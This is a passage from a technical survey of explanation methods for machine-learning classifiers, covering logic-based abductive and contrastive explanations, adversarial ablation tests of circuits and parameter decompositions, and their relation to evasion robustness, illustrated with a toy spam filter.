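*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compares six explainers and lists descriptive accuracy separately from stability and robustness. It measures descriptive accuracy by removing the most relevant features. An explainer is stable if it gives the same result each time it runs on the same input. One explainer, LEMNA, failed this test on a classifier that detects malicious PDF files. Some of the features it rated most relevant in one run received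 very little relevance in the next.

That kind of instability does count against an explainer. The file and the classifier were the same in both runs, so the classifier's reasoning can't have changed. The difference came from the random samples LEMNA uses to estimate its scores, and at least one of the estimates must have been poor.

Warnecke and colleagues call an explainer robust if an adversary can't alter the input in a way that disconnects the explanation from the prediction. They judged this from earlier attacks and ran no new ones. Their definition allows the explanation to change. The change from "winner, prize" to "winner, free" would be acceptable, because each list describes how the filter reached its decision about that message.

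## The view that a complete explanation is a guarantee: logic-based explanations

When the basic spam filter flags "winner prize free", the explanation "winner, prize" does well on both ablation scores. But the filter lets through "winner prize meeting agenda", which also contains both words, with a score of −1. Researchers who work with formal logic see this as a defect in the explanation, because if it also fits a message that got through, it can't be the whole reason the first one was flagged. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) gives the example of an explanation that is consistent with both a declined loan application and an approved one.

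Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, proposed a stricter standard, under which the values of the features named in an explanation must guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. Such an explanation is provably true of the classifier rather than an estimate of which features matter, and it rules out every evasion that leaves the named features unchanged.

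### Two kinds of explanation

Let v be the input in question, κ(x) the class that the classifier gives to any input x, and c the class it gives to v. A set X of features is sufficient for the decision if

for every possible input x: if x_i = v_i for all i in X, then κ(x) = c

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is dropped from it. It explains why the classifier predicted the class it did.

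A contrastive explanation answers the question "why not another class?" It is a set Y of features for which

there is an input x with x_i = v_i for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c

Again, no smaller part of Y may have this property. In both definitions, "minimal" means only that every member is needed, so another explanation of the same decision could have fewer features.

Ablation sufficiency checks only one of the inputs that the definition of a sufficient set covers, the one with all the unnamed words removed.

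### The spam filter again

The basic filter uses six words as features, each either present or absent in a message. For "winner prize free", changing any of these features lowers the score.

| Word | In the message? | Fall in the score if this changes |
|---|---|---|
| winner | present | 3 |
| prize | present | 2 |
| free | present | 1 |
| meeting | absent | 2 |
| agenda | absent | 2 |
| regards | absent | 1 |

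The message scores 4 and the filter flags anything above 0, so the decision survives any changes that cost 3 or less in total.

Fixing only "winner" and "prize" as present lets the other four features change. Removing "free" and adding the three innocent words lowers the score by 6, to −2, so this set isn't sufficient. If "winner", "prize" and "free" must be present and "meeting" must be absent, only "agenda" and "regards" can change. Adding both leaves a score of 1, so these four features are sufficient. They are also minimal, because letting any one of them change would allow the score to fall to 0 or below.

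The formal explanation lists the absence of an innocent word, which the ablation explanation left out. Any abductive explanation of this message must list such an absence, because adding the three innocent words lowers the score to −1 even with all three sales words held fixed. Such an explanation would therefore have warned the filter's owner, who corrected the spelling of "winner" and "prize" but overlooked the innocent words.

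There are eight abductive explanations, and one doesn't include "winner". If "prize" and "free" are present and all three innocent words are absent, the filter flags the message with or without "winner". So a correct abductive explanation can omit the word with the largest weight. An abductive explanation gives a set of features that guarantees the decision, but it doesn't show which features had the most influence.

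"Meeting, agenda" is a contrastive explanation. Adding both words lowers the score to 0, which the filter doesn't flag, while adding only one leaves it at 2. "Winner, prize" is another, since removing both words lowers the score to −1.

Like an ablation explanation, a contrastive explanation reveals an evasion only if the adversary is allowed to make a change that has the same effect on the filter.

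### Why each kind determines the other

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derives a duality between abductive and contrastive explanations. Each abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that includes at least one from every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. Such sets are called minimal hitting sets.

Suppose a set X shares no feature with some contrastive explanation Y. Then all the features in Y can change while X stays fixed, and changing Y can change the decision, so X isn't sufficient.

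For the other direction, suppose X meets every contrastive explanation but isn't sufficient. Then some input agrees with v on all of X and gets a different class. The features on which this input differs from v include a contrastive explanation, and none of them is in X, so X doesn't meet that explanation, which contradicts the assumption. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the sets that meet every contrastive explanation, and the minimal ones are the abductive explanations. The same reasoning works with abductive and contrastive explanations exchanged.

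In the filter, "winner, prize" fails because it shares no word with the contrastive set "meeting, agenda". Requiring "meeting" to be absent fixes that. But the resulting set still shares no word with "free, agenda, regards", which is also contrastive, because removing "free" and adding the other two words lowers the score by exactly 4. Requiring "free" to be present fixes this last failure.

To evade the filter, a spammer must therefore change at least one feature in every abductive explanation of the original message. An abductive explanation is in effect a list of features to guard. If the owner could stop the spammer from changing any of the four features, no altered version of this message would get through.

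The duality also helps with computation. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that it is often quicker to collect contrastive examples, and then find the smallest set of features that includes at least one from each, than to search for the smallest abductive explanation directly.

### Explanations within a limited distance

Adversaries who alter images usually have to keep the alteration small, but the definitions so far let unnamed pixels take any value. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, therefore restricted them to inputs within a distance ε of the original. A set X is now sufficient if

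for every x with ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε: if x_i = v_i for all i in X, then κ(x) = c

If X is the empty set, it imposes no condition on any feature, and what remains is

for every x with ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε: κ(x) = c

A classifier is usually defined as robust at an input v if no change of up to ε alters its prediction. This is equivalent to the empty set being a sufficient explanation at v, since the prediction holds without fixing any features. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) add in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* that the empty set is then the only abductive explanation, and no contrastive explanation exists.

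For the filter, distance can simply be the number of words that the spammer adds or removes.

| Changes allowed | Lowest possible score | An abductive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | the empty set |
| 2 | −1 | winner and prize present, meeting absent |
| 3 | −3 | winner, prize and free present, meeting absent |

Allowing more than three changes does not change the explanations, because no contrastive explanation of this message involves more than three words. The shortest involve two, which is also the fewest changes that get the message through. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that this link holds generally for distances that count changed features.

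A distance-restricted explanation lists the features that must stay fixed so that no allowed change can alter the decision. These can be quite different from the features the classifier relied on. In the first row of the table, where one change is allowed, the explanation is empty, although "winner", "prize" and "free" produced the score of 4. Likewise, if a network is robust at a photograph of a dog for a given ε, the explanation at that ε is empty and doesn't mention ears or a snout. The list means little unless ε is stated with it.

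*Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes the restriction as a trade-off. The explanation no longer holds for all inputs, but existing tools for checking robustness can compute it.

### What the guarantee doesn't cover

The guarantee applies only to changes in features the explanation does not name. If the explanation is "winner, prize and free present, meeting absent", the spammer can add "agenda" and "regards" and the filter will still flag the message. But misspelling "winner" and "prize" lowers the score to −1. The explanation is still true, because it covers only messages that contain those words.

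A complete explanation guarantees only that some changes won't alter the decision. The fewer features it needs, the more changes the guarantee covers. Only an empty explanation, one with no features, rules out all evasion within the allowed changes.

*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) extends the guarantee slightly by letting each named feature range over a set of values instead of a single one. For example, a pixel in the explanation might have any brightness between 0.6 and 0.9 without affecting the decision. The guarantee then covers some changes to the named features as well, but this doesn't help with the filter, whose features have only two values each.

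The guarantee also holds only for a single input. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that no classifier with real-valued features and more than one class can be robust at every input, however small ε is. The class must change at some point between two inputs of different classes, and the classifier isn't robust at that point. They conclude that researchers are wrong to certify a network by checking a sample of test inputs.

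That claim seems too strong. A boundary elsewhere in the space doesn't refute a proof about one particular photograph, and a picture on the boundary between "dog" and "wolf" may be one that people can't classify either. But the result does mean that a guarantee for one message or photograph can't be assumed to hold for the next.

### What the explanations cost

The basic method of Ignatiev and colleagues starts with every feature fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, a solver checks whether any setting of the released features changes the class. If so, the method fixes the latest feature again and moves on.

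For the filter, releasing "regards" and then "agenda" lowers the worst-case score to 3 and then 1. Releasing "meeting" as well would lower it to −1, so "meeting" stays in the explanation. "Free", "prize" and "winner" stay too, which leaves the four-feature explanation given earlier. Releasing "winner" first would have produced the explanation that omits it. The result therefore depends on the order of release, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one order over another.

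This takes one solver call per feature. Finding the smallest explanation is much harder and can take exponentially many calls. For a neural network, even a single call is difficult. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that these queries are NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to run in a manageable time as networks grow.

According to Huang and Marques-Silva, earlier methods could explain networks with about 20 ReLU units. By using a robustness tool as the solver, they explained decisions of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. Each explanation needed only five calls to the tool because the networks had five input features, but Huang and Marques-Silva allowed up to 4,800 seconds per call.

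If a solver runs out of time before showing whether a feature matters, the safe response is to keep the feature in the explanation. *VeriX* (2022), which applies this kind of procedure to image networks, notes that the guarantee remains sound but the explanation may be larger than necessary.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) show how much larger these explanations can be in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. They explained how a network with roughly 230,000 ReLU units classified a handwritten digit, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.25. The standard explanation covered so much of the image that they considered it useless.

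To fix this, they report the unresolved pixels separately from those for which the solver found a change of class. The pixels with a known change of class covered only a small part of the picture and showed a recognisable way to turn the digit into another one. In later checks, the method lets unresolved pixels vary instead of holding them fixed, which makes changes of class easier to find. It can handle networks with hundreds of thousands of units, but it leaves some pixels marked "unknown".

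### Releasing many pixels at once

A faster method would release pixels in batches, but checking them individually isn't enough, because pixels that are safe to release alone may not be safe to release together. Similarly, adding either "meeting" or "agenda" to the message is harmless, but adding both gets it past the filter.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) solves this with the same sort of budget as in the filter example. It computes a limit on how much each pixel can help another class catch up with the predicted one. It then releases pixels, starting with those that have the lowest limits, as long as the sum of their limits stays within the predicted class's lead. In the filter these limits are exact because the score is a plain sum. In a network they are overestimates, so FAME may keep pixels it could have released. After each round it recalculates the limits, which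 are tighter now that fewer pixels are undecided, and tries to release more.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX that uses an exact solver. They used two networks that recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) and two that recognise traffic signs (GTSRB). Each cell gives the average number of features in an explanation, followed by the average time in seconds.

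| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 / 13.9 | 225 / 8.8 | 224 / 13.7 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 / 56.7 | 122 / 5.6 | 114 / 33.8 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 / 56.2 | 333 / 5.3 | 333 / 9.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 / 185.0 | 322 / 7.4 | 322 / 138.1 |

FAME was faster on every network, by a factor of 25 on the last. The paper also describes FAME's explanations as consistently smaller, but they were slightly larger on the fully connected traffic-sign network. FAME can produce a smaller explanation than VeriX+ even though only VeriX+ guarantees a minimal one. Minimal means only that no feature can be dropped from the explanation, and releasing features in a different order can lead to a smaller one.

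The averages exclude pictures on which the network was already robust, whose explanations would have been empty. The remaining explanations are still hard to read. Even the 122 pixels that FAME kept for the convolutional network are about a sixth of a digit's 784 pixels, and that was when each pixel could change by at most 0.05.

Boumazouza and colleagues also applied FAME to a small ResNet that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. They believe these are the first formal explanations for a network of that kind, but acknowledge that FAME's estimates become less precise as networks get deeper.

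### Causal explanations of photographs

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, start from the theory of causation instead of logic. They call a set of pixels sufficient if the network still gives the original class when everything else is masked, and no smaller part of the set is enough. A set is necessary if masking it changes the class, and complete if it is both sufficient and necessary. These definitions closely resemble the ablation tests, but use the predicted class instead of its probability.

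Passing such a test against one masked background doesn't guarantee much. In one example, ResNet50 needed only a small group of pixels from a photograph to recognise a ladybug. When Kelly and Chockler restored at most 20 more pixels, the answer changed to "eft", a young newt. It changed back to "ladybug" when they restored the whole photograph.

They therefore define a stronger kind of sufficiency that has to hold across a set of backgrounds, and prove that it coincides with the abductive explanation when the set contains every possible input. Contrastive explanations are also actual causes, as that theory defines them. How much an explanation guarantees therefore depends on how many backgrounds it has to hold across.

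Kelly and Chockler prove that computing their explanations exactly is intractable, so their software approximates them. It ranks pixels by estimated causal influence and adds them in that order until the chosen pixels produce the original class with enough confidence and the remaining pixels no longer do. This took about 6 seconds per photograph on ResNet50 and 16 on a vision transformer. The sufficient sets averaged around 4% of the picture, but restoring the network's original confidence required about 53%.

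A patch covering 4% of a photograph is far easier to inspect than a formal explanation. But the software doesn't check every background, so the ladybug problem can recur, and an adversary could look for the few extra pixels that cause it. Kelly and Chockler say that logic-based explanations can be computed only for restricted models, such as linear ones, and so don't suit image classifiers. FAME and the work of De Palma and colleagues show that this is too pessimistic, although their networks classify small pictures.

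### Inputs that never occur

If an explanation must hold for every possible input, it has to name more pixels to cover cases no user cares about. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, so an unrestricted explanation of a dog photograph has to guarantee the answer "dog" even when static fills all the other pixels. Hase and colleagues worried that ablation tests depend on how a classifier responds to strange inputs, and this definition includes all such inputs.

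Marques-Silva accepts that some inputs may be impossible, and describes work that adds constraints to exclude them. Suppose that in ordinary mail "agenda" appears only in messages that also contain "meeting". A message without "meeting" then can't contain "agenda" either. If "winner" and "prize" are present and "meeting" is absent, only "free" and "regards" can still change, and the score can't fall below 2. Those three features are therefore a sufficient explanation, compared with four without the constraint.

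Spammers, however, don't have to write like ordinary correspondents. The message "winner prize agenda regards" satisfies all three conditions but scores 0, so it gets through. The constraint was true of past mail, but it excluded the input that an adversary would send. For a guarantee against evasion, the constraints have to describe what the adversary can do, whether or not anyone has done it before.

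The same difficulty affects probabilistic explanations, which Marques-Silva describes as a way to make explanations smaller. They require the decision to hold for most settings of the unnamed features instead of all. With "winner" and "prize" present and "meeting" absent, the other three words can be present or absent in eight combinations, and the filter flags seven of them. That might satisfy an ordinary user, but the filter does not flag the eighth, which is again "winner prize agenda regards".

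For images, limiting the distance answers the objection better. A picture within a small ε of the original looks much like it, so such inputs are realistic and available to an adversary. Text has no equally good measure, because a count of changed words ignores what they mean.

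## The view that explanations of a model's inner parts must survive worst-case tests

A logic-based explanation must hold for any values of the features it doesn't mention. Some circuit researchers want a similar guarantee about the inside of a network. They argue that if an explanation treats certain units as unimportant, removing any combination of them should barely change the output. An average ablation score can't establish this, because the errors in a false explanation can cancel out.

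Suppose three units feed an image network's score for "dog", and the network labels the image "dog" when the score is above 2. On one photograph the units contribute 5, 5 and −5, for a total of 5. An explanation that names only the first unit looks perfect on both ablation tests. Switching off the other two units leaves the score at 5, and switching off the first lowers it to 0. But switching off only the second unit also lowers the score to 0, although the explanation treats that unit as unimportant. In adversarial ablation, a critic searches for such failures by choosing which supposedly unimportant parts to remove.

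### Errors that cancel in causal scrubbing

Errors can also cancel between inputs. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a test of explanations of a network's internals, based on resample ablation. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* as a way to evaluate hypotheses about what information each part of a model holds and how the model combines it. For example, a researcher might propose that a unit registers only whether a film review contains the word "not". If the review contains "not", the test replaces the unit's activation with its activation on another review that contains the word; if it doesn't, the test uses another review without it. The test replaces the activations of supposedly irrelevant parts with those from any review. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well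 as before.

A small example shows how a false hypothesis can pass the test. Suppose there are only four reviews, all equally common: "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad". A poor sentiment classifier ignores "not" and outputs "positive" whenever a review contains "good". A researcher wrongly proposes that the classifier uses only "not". Under this hypothesis, the test may swap "good" and "bad" as long as it leaves "not" unchanged.

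For the review "good", the test therefore draws either "good" or "bad", runs the classifier on that word, and compares the decision with the true class of the original review.

| Review | True class | Decision | Correct before | Correct after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | positive | positive | 100% | 50% |
| not good | negative | positive | 0% | 50% |
| bad | negative | negative | 100% | 50% |
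| not bad | positive | negative | 0% | 50% |

Resampling makes the classifier worse on two reviews and better on the other two, so its average accuracy is 50% both before and after. The hypothesis therefore gets a perfect score, even though the classifier ignores the only word the researcher says it uses. This cancellation can happen more easily when a classifier makes many mistakes, because resampling can correct more of them by accident.

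One remedy is to judge a hypothesis by the worst experiment it permits instead of the average one. The false hypothesis lets a critic swap "good" and "bad" in every review except the two containing "not", which lowers accuracy from 50% to 0%. The true hypothesis, that only "good" and "bad" matter, lets the critic add or remove "not" but change nothing else. These edits never change the classifier's decisions, so accuracy stays at 50% in every experiment.

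Comparing decisions instead of accuracy would also expose this error, since the classifier repeats its original decision only half the time after resampling. But it would not expose the error about the three units, where switching off both unnamed units does not change the score. Scoring the worst experiment exposes both errors, but it is a poor measure of how wrong a hypothesis is, because a hypothesis that fails in one experiment out of thousands can get the same score as one that fails in all of them.

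### Three published circuits on their worst inputs

Garriga-Alonso later helped to apply worst-case scoring to circuits that other researchers had already published. In that work, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, examined three circuits in small language models. Each circuit was supposed to account for one narrow skill:

- In the indirect object task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with the name "Tiffany".
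- In the greater-than task, it has to complete "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with two digits higher than 94.
- In the docstring task, it reads a computer function and a partial description of the function's parameters, and has to name the next parameter.

For each task they took 1,000 ordinary inputs and 1,000 inputs to supply replacement activations, and tested all one million pairs. They ran the model with everything outside the circuit resampled, and compared its predictions for the next word with those of the intact model. If M(w) is the probability that the intact model gives to word w, and C(w) is the probability when only the circuit sees the real input, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

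D = Σ M(w) log(M(w)/C(w)), summed over all words w

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and grows quickly when the circuit gives a low probability to a word that the model gives a high probability. With two classes, if the model gives "dog" a probability of 90% and the circuit gives it 50%, the divergence is 0.37. If the circuit gives it only 1%, the divergence is 3.8.

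| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair | Standard deviations from average to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 3.1 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 5.6 |
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 5.6 |

The greater-than circuit did best, giving the same most likely answer as the model even on its ten worst pairs. Most of these pairs combined a late year such as 1694, which allows only a few endings, with a replacement year such as 1601, which allows nearly all of them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point out that this pattern was predictable.

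The docstring circuit failed in a less predictable way. Seven of its ten worst pairs used the same replacement input, a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit ranked "file" first, although the function being completed had no such parameter and the full model ranked a different word first. Some part of the model outside the circuit was apparently passing on parameter names.

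On the worst pair for the indirect object circuit, the model correctly chose "Tiffany" and the circuit chose "them". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst sentences involved romantic objects, and suggested that parts outside the circuit might become active only in such contexts. The ten worst pairs support this only weakly. Six mention a kiss or a necklace, but the four with a kiss all use the same sentence about Erica and Justin, and the remaining four pairs mention a basketball. Gender fits better, because in all ten pairs a man gives something to a woman, and the sentence that supplies the replacement activations appears to name only men.

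The sizes of these divergences are hard to interpret. One of the ten pairs has a reported divergence of 13.50, but the model and the circuit both rank "Allison" first, and the word scores listed for that pair imply a much smaller divergence. The figures are therefore safer for comparing inputs and circuits than for judging how far a circuit's answer is from the model's.

The researchers who found the circuits had tested them against a narrower range of replacements. For the indirect object task, they changed the names but kept the place and the object. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let these vary too, because the published account of the circuit gives them no role. That is a fair test of the account, but it goes beyond the kind of replacements used to score the circuit. They therefore repeated the experiment with the original kind. The averages fell, but the worst pairs were now about 15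 standard deviations from the average for the indirect object circuit and 10 for the docstring circuit. On the worst of these inputs, the indirect object circuit confidently predicted a name from the replacement sentence or the giver's name. So the circuits also failed on some inputs under the kind of replacements their discoverers had used.

These are the worst results from random sampling, and nobody searched for worse ones. Random sampling can put a reliable limit on a high percentile. For example, with 1,049 independent draws, the 1,044th smallest value has a 95% chance of being at least as large as the true 99th percentile. Random sampling can't put such a limit on the maximum, because a failure that occurs in one pair out of a billion will probably never turn up. The objects in the indirect object sentences also came from a list of only eight, so the circuit may do worse on objects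 outside that list.

### Splitting a network's weights into parts

An experimenter can also search directly for the worst ablation and use the result to build a better explanation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire and outside collaborators, does this with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition.

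They decompose the network's weights, the fixed numbers that it learned in training. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, decomposes the activations, which change with every input. Each layer multiplies its incoming activations by several tables of weights. The method approximates each table W by a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent computes V · a, which measures how far the incoming activations, a, point in the direction V. It then multiplies the direction U by this number and adds the result to the output. There can be more subcomponents than the table has rows or columns, so the method can separate calculations that share the same units. A remainder holds whatever the sum of the subcomponents misses, and training keeps it small.

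Only some subcomponents should matter for a given word in a text. A second network estimates which ones do by assigning each subcomponent a causal importance value g between 0 and 1 at every position. A value of 1 means that removing the subcomponent there would change the output, while 0 means that it can be removed, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, this second network has several times as many weights as the language model it helps to explain.

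To test the importance values, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r, with r anywhere from 0 to 1

If g is 1, the mask is always 1, so the subcomponent stays. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 (removed) to 1 (kept). An adversary chooses r for all the subcomponents at once to push the output as far as possible from the original. It uses projected gradient descent, the algorithm that attackers use to alter images, but changes the masks instead of the input.

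Training then adjusts the subcomponents and their importance values to keep the output close to the original under both these attacks and random masks. Other terms in the training objective favour decompositions in which few subcomponents are important at any one position and each is important on few texts. Without these terms, the method could rate every subcomponent as important, which would leave the adversary nothing to remove.

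### Why unimportant parts must be removable in any combination

Removing all the unimportant parts together would take much less computation than searching through combinations, but it would miss the error in the "dog" example, where the unnamed units contribute 5 and −5 and cancel. Bushnaq and colleagues count both parts of such a pair as important, because removing either one alone changes the output.

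They also give an example of a worthless explanation that reproduces every output. For each text x in the training data, the explanation has a component that makes the network produce exactly its original output on x. This component has an importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other text. One last component, with an importance of 0 everywhere, makes the components add up to the network's real weights.

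This decomposition reproduces the network perfectly on all the training texts and needs only one component for each. But it is just a lookup table of texts and answers. Someone could write it without examining the network's weights, and it would not show what the network will do with a new text.

Removing all the unimportant components at once doesn't expose the trick, because the one component that remains was built to give the right answer by itself. An adversary who is allowed to keep some of them can expose it. Suppose the texts are film reviews, and the adversary runs the network on one review while keeping the components invented for a hundred others. Those components weren't designed to work together, so they are likely to disrupt the answer.

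The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations of single texts into an explanation of a whole skill, such as closing brackets. Suppose the set of components S₁ explains the output on the text x₁, and S₂ explains the output on x₂. If unimportant components are harmless in any combination, a network that keeps both sets will respond correctly to both texts. With the lookup table, merging two entries could make both fail.

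### What the search found

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights that they had trained themselves. The decomposition ended with 9,972 live subcomponents, meaning those that ever matter noticeably. At each position in a text, the model used an average of 205 of them, or about 2%. The number of ways to keep or remove the other 9,767 has nearly 3,000 digits, so the adversary has to search rather than try them all.

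Even without an adversary, the explanation loses some of the model's ability. The original model's loss, or average error in predicting the next token, was 2.71. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raised the loss to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Random masks gave a loss of 2.84.

The adversary did far more damage, and the amount depended on how long it searched.

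| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the model's text still made some sense. By 320 steps, the adversary could drastically change the output by removing only subcomponents the method had labelled unimportant. The divergence was still rising, so these figures don't measure the worst case. A claim that the decomposition "survives adversarial ablation" would mean very little without the number of steps.

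Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their parameter decomposition with transcoders, which replace some of a network's layers with simpler imitations. A transcoder can receive either the original network's activations or activations that already contain errors from earlier imitations. The best transcoder trained and tested on the original activations raised the loss by only 0.18, but transcoders trained this way raised it by about 2.9 to 3.5 when the test included the earlier errors. The parameter decomposition raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in both tests. It did worse than the best transcoder on the original activations, but its results depended much less on the choice of test.

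However, an explanation that survives more tests is not necessarily the only true one. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran their method again from a different random start, the directions that the subcomponents read and wrote had an average similarity of about 0.5 to their closest matches in the first run, where 1 means identical directions. For whole subcomponents, the average similarity was 0.28. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

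### How much robustness to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring a decomposition to survive every possible ablation would rule out good explanations, because a network in superposition contains many calculations that overlap slightly. On a given input, most of these calculations are not in use, but each still adds a little noise to the output.

Suppose 200 such parts affect the score for "dog", half raising it by 0.05 each and half lowering it by 0.05 each, so that together they contribute nothing. If an experimenter removes each part with a probability of one half, the score typically changes by about 0.35. An adversary who removes only the hundred parts that raise the score lowers it by 5, which could easily change the decision. Random ablation would almost always miss this. But it seems odd to say that the network recognised the dog by means of 200 tiny effects that nearly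 always cancel.

Their adversary therefore has to use the same choice of r for every text in a batch. It can't easily exploit accidental noise in one text, because the same removal would affect the others differently. A removal that does damage across many texts is more likely to reflect a systematic flaw in the decomposition. The 40.2 figure comes from a search under this restriction, so noise in individual texts does not fully explain it. Bushnaq and colleagues think that a substantially more robust decomposition is possible.

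The test may also be too strict because it works on single subcomponents. If the method has split one mechanism into two pieces that only make sense together, the adversary can still remove one piece and keep the other.

They admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but as a practical one they propose that researchers ask which ablations they might realistically perform when studying or editing the model, and on which texts. Someone who wants to erase what a model knows about biology would remove the subcomponents that matter for biology and expect the model to behave as before on everything else. The decomposition needs to hold up under removals like that one, and it matters much less if it fails under an intricate combination of ablations that someone would choose only to break it.

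Bushnaq and colleagues tried one such edit, on a subcomponent that helps the model complete emoticons. They changed the direction it writes so that the model would favour the letter "o" after a colon, and it did. Conventional retraining on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, and they acknowledge that they picked a favourable case. A successful edit is still useful evidence for an explanation, because it tests a prediction about an intervention that was not part of the training.

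Their practical answer makes sense for a researcher who decides which ablations to perform. It also means two people with different plans can reasonably disagree about whether the same explanation is good enough.

### Matching the steps as well as the output

Every test so far compares outputs, but two calculations can have the same output and reach it differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is explanatorily faithful over some range of data to the extent that

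sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i

where xᵢ stands for the model's activations at layer i, and sᵢ for the activations that the explanation predicts there.

The basic spam filter recognises six words, so it can distinguish only 64 combinations of them. Someone could "explain" the filter with a list of these combinations and their scores. The list would be behaviourally faithful, because it would match the filter on every message. It would not be explanatorily faithful, because the filter reaches its score by adding 3 for "winner", then 2 for "prize", and so on, while the list contains no word weights or running total.

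This definition rules out lookup tables more directly than adversarial ablation does, but "closely match" also leaves open how close the match must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that people can interpret a network only at a chosen level of precision, and that the right level depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone who needs a guarantee about the model's behaviour needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly. At the highest precision, an explanation would have to include a lot of noise.

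Bushnaq and colleagues do not train their decomposition to reproduce the activations inside the network, because reproducing them perfectly would mean reproducing the noise from superposition. Even so, it matches the activations only slightly less well than a version they trained to do so. Leaving out the noise makes an explanation less faithful on a strict reading of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, though on a looser reading the omission is what makes the explanation valuable.

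The definition also compares the explanation with the model only on a range of ordinary data, with nothing removed. An explanation could match every layer on that data and still be wrong about what would happen if some part were missing, which adversarial ablation tests.

### The critic and the evader are different adversaries

The word "adversarial" appears in research on both ablation and evasion, and attackers in both can use the same search algorithm. But the two kinds of attacker change different things and have different goals.

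| | Adversarial ablation | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary changes | parts of the network | the input |
| What stays the same | the input | the network |
| Limit on the changes | only parts that the explanation treats as unimportant | only edits that leave the true class the same |
| What success proves | the explanation is wrong | the classifier is wrong |

An explanation can survive every possible ablation and still describe a classifier that is easy to evade. In the basic spam filter, each word weight can count as a separate part. For the message "winner prize free", the important parts are the weights of those three words and the 2 that the filter subtracts. The weights of "meeting", "agenda" and "regards" are unimportant because those words aren't in the message. A critic can remove these three weights in any of the eight possible combinations and the score is still 4, so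 the explanation passes even the worst-case test.

The spammer can still get the message through by adding those three words. This doesn't refute the explanation, which was about the original message. The weights of the added words are important for the new message, so a correct explanation of its classification would name them.

An input can also be a counterexample to an explanation even though the model handles it correctly. For the sentence about Tiffany and Sean, the indirect object circuit chose "them", but the intact language model correctly chose "Tiffany".

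The practical standard that Bushnaq and colleagues propose lets an explanation ignore parts that are barely in use and add only a little noise, so it may even leave out what an evader needs. In experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, attackers changed a network's decision by exploiting this kind of overlap between features. The critic in adversarial ablation can only weaken or remove the unused parts, whereas an evader can alter the image so that many of them become active together. If evasion of a real image classifier works this way, an explanation that omits the noise could be accurate enough for studying and editing the network without showing how someone might evade it.

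## Whether the properties rise and fall together in experiments

The two spam filters showed that faithfulness and evasion robustness don't imply each other. The properties could still be correlated in practice, as height and weight are. If trained networks become harder to evade and easier to explain at the same time, improving one property should bring some gain in the other.

The studies on this are hard to compare, partly because some use "robustness" differently, to mean staying accurate when the data changes without any adversary (robustness to distribution shift).

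### Adversarial training

Most of the evidence comes from adversarial training, the usual defence against evasion. The developer attacks the network during training and teaches it to give the altered pictures their correct class. This means looking for weights θ that achieve

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

where L is the network's error, y is the true class and δ is an allowed alteration. The maximum stands for the attacker, usually an algorithm such as PGD, and the minimum stands for the developer.

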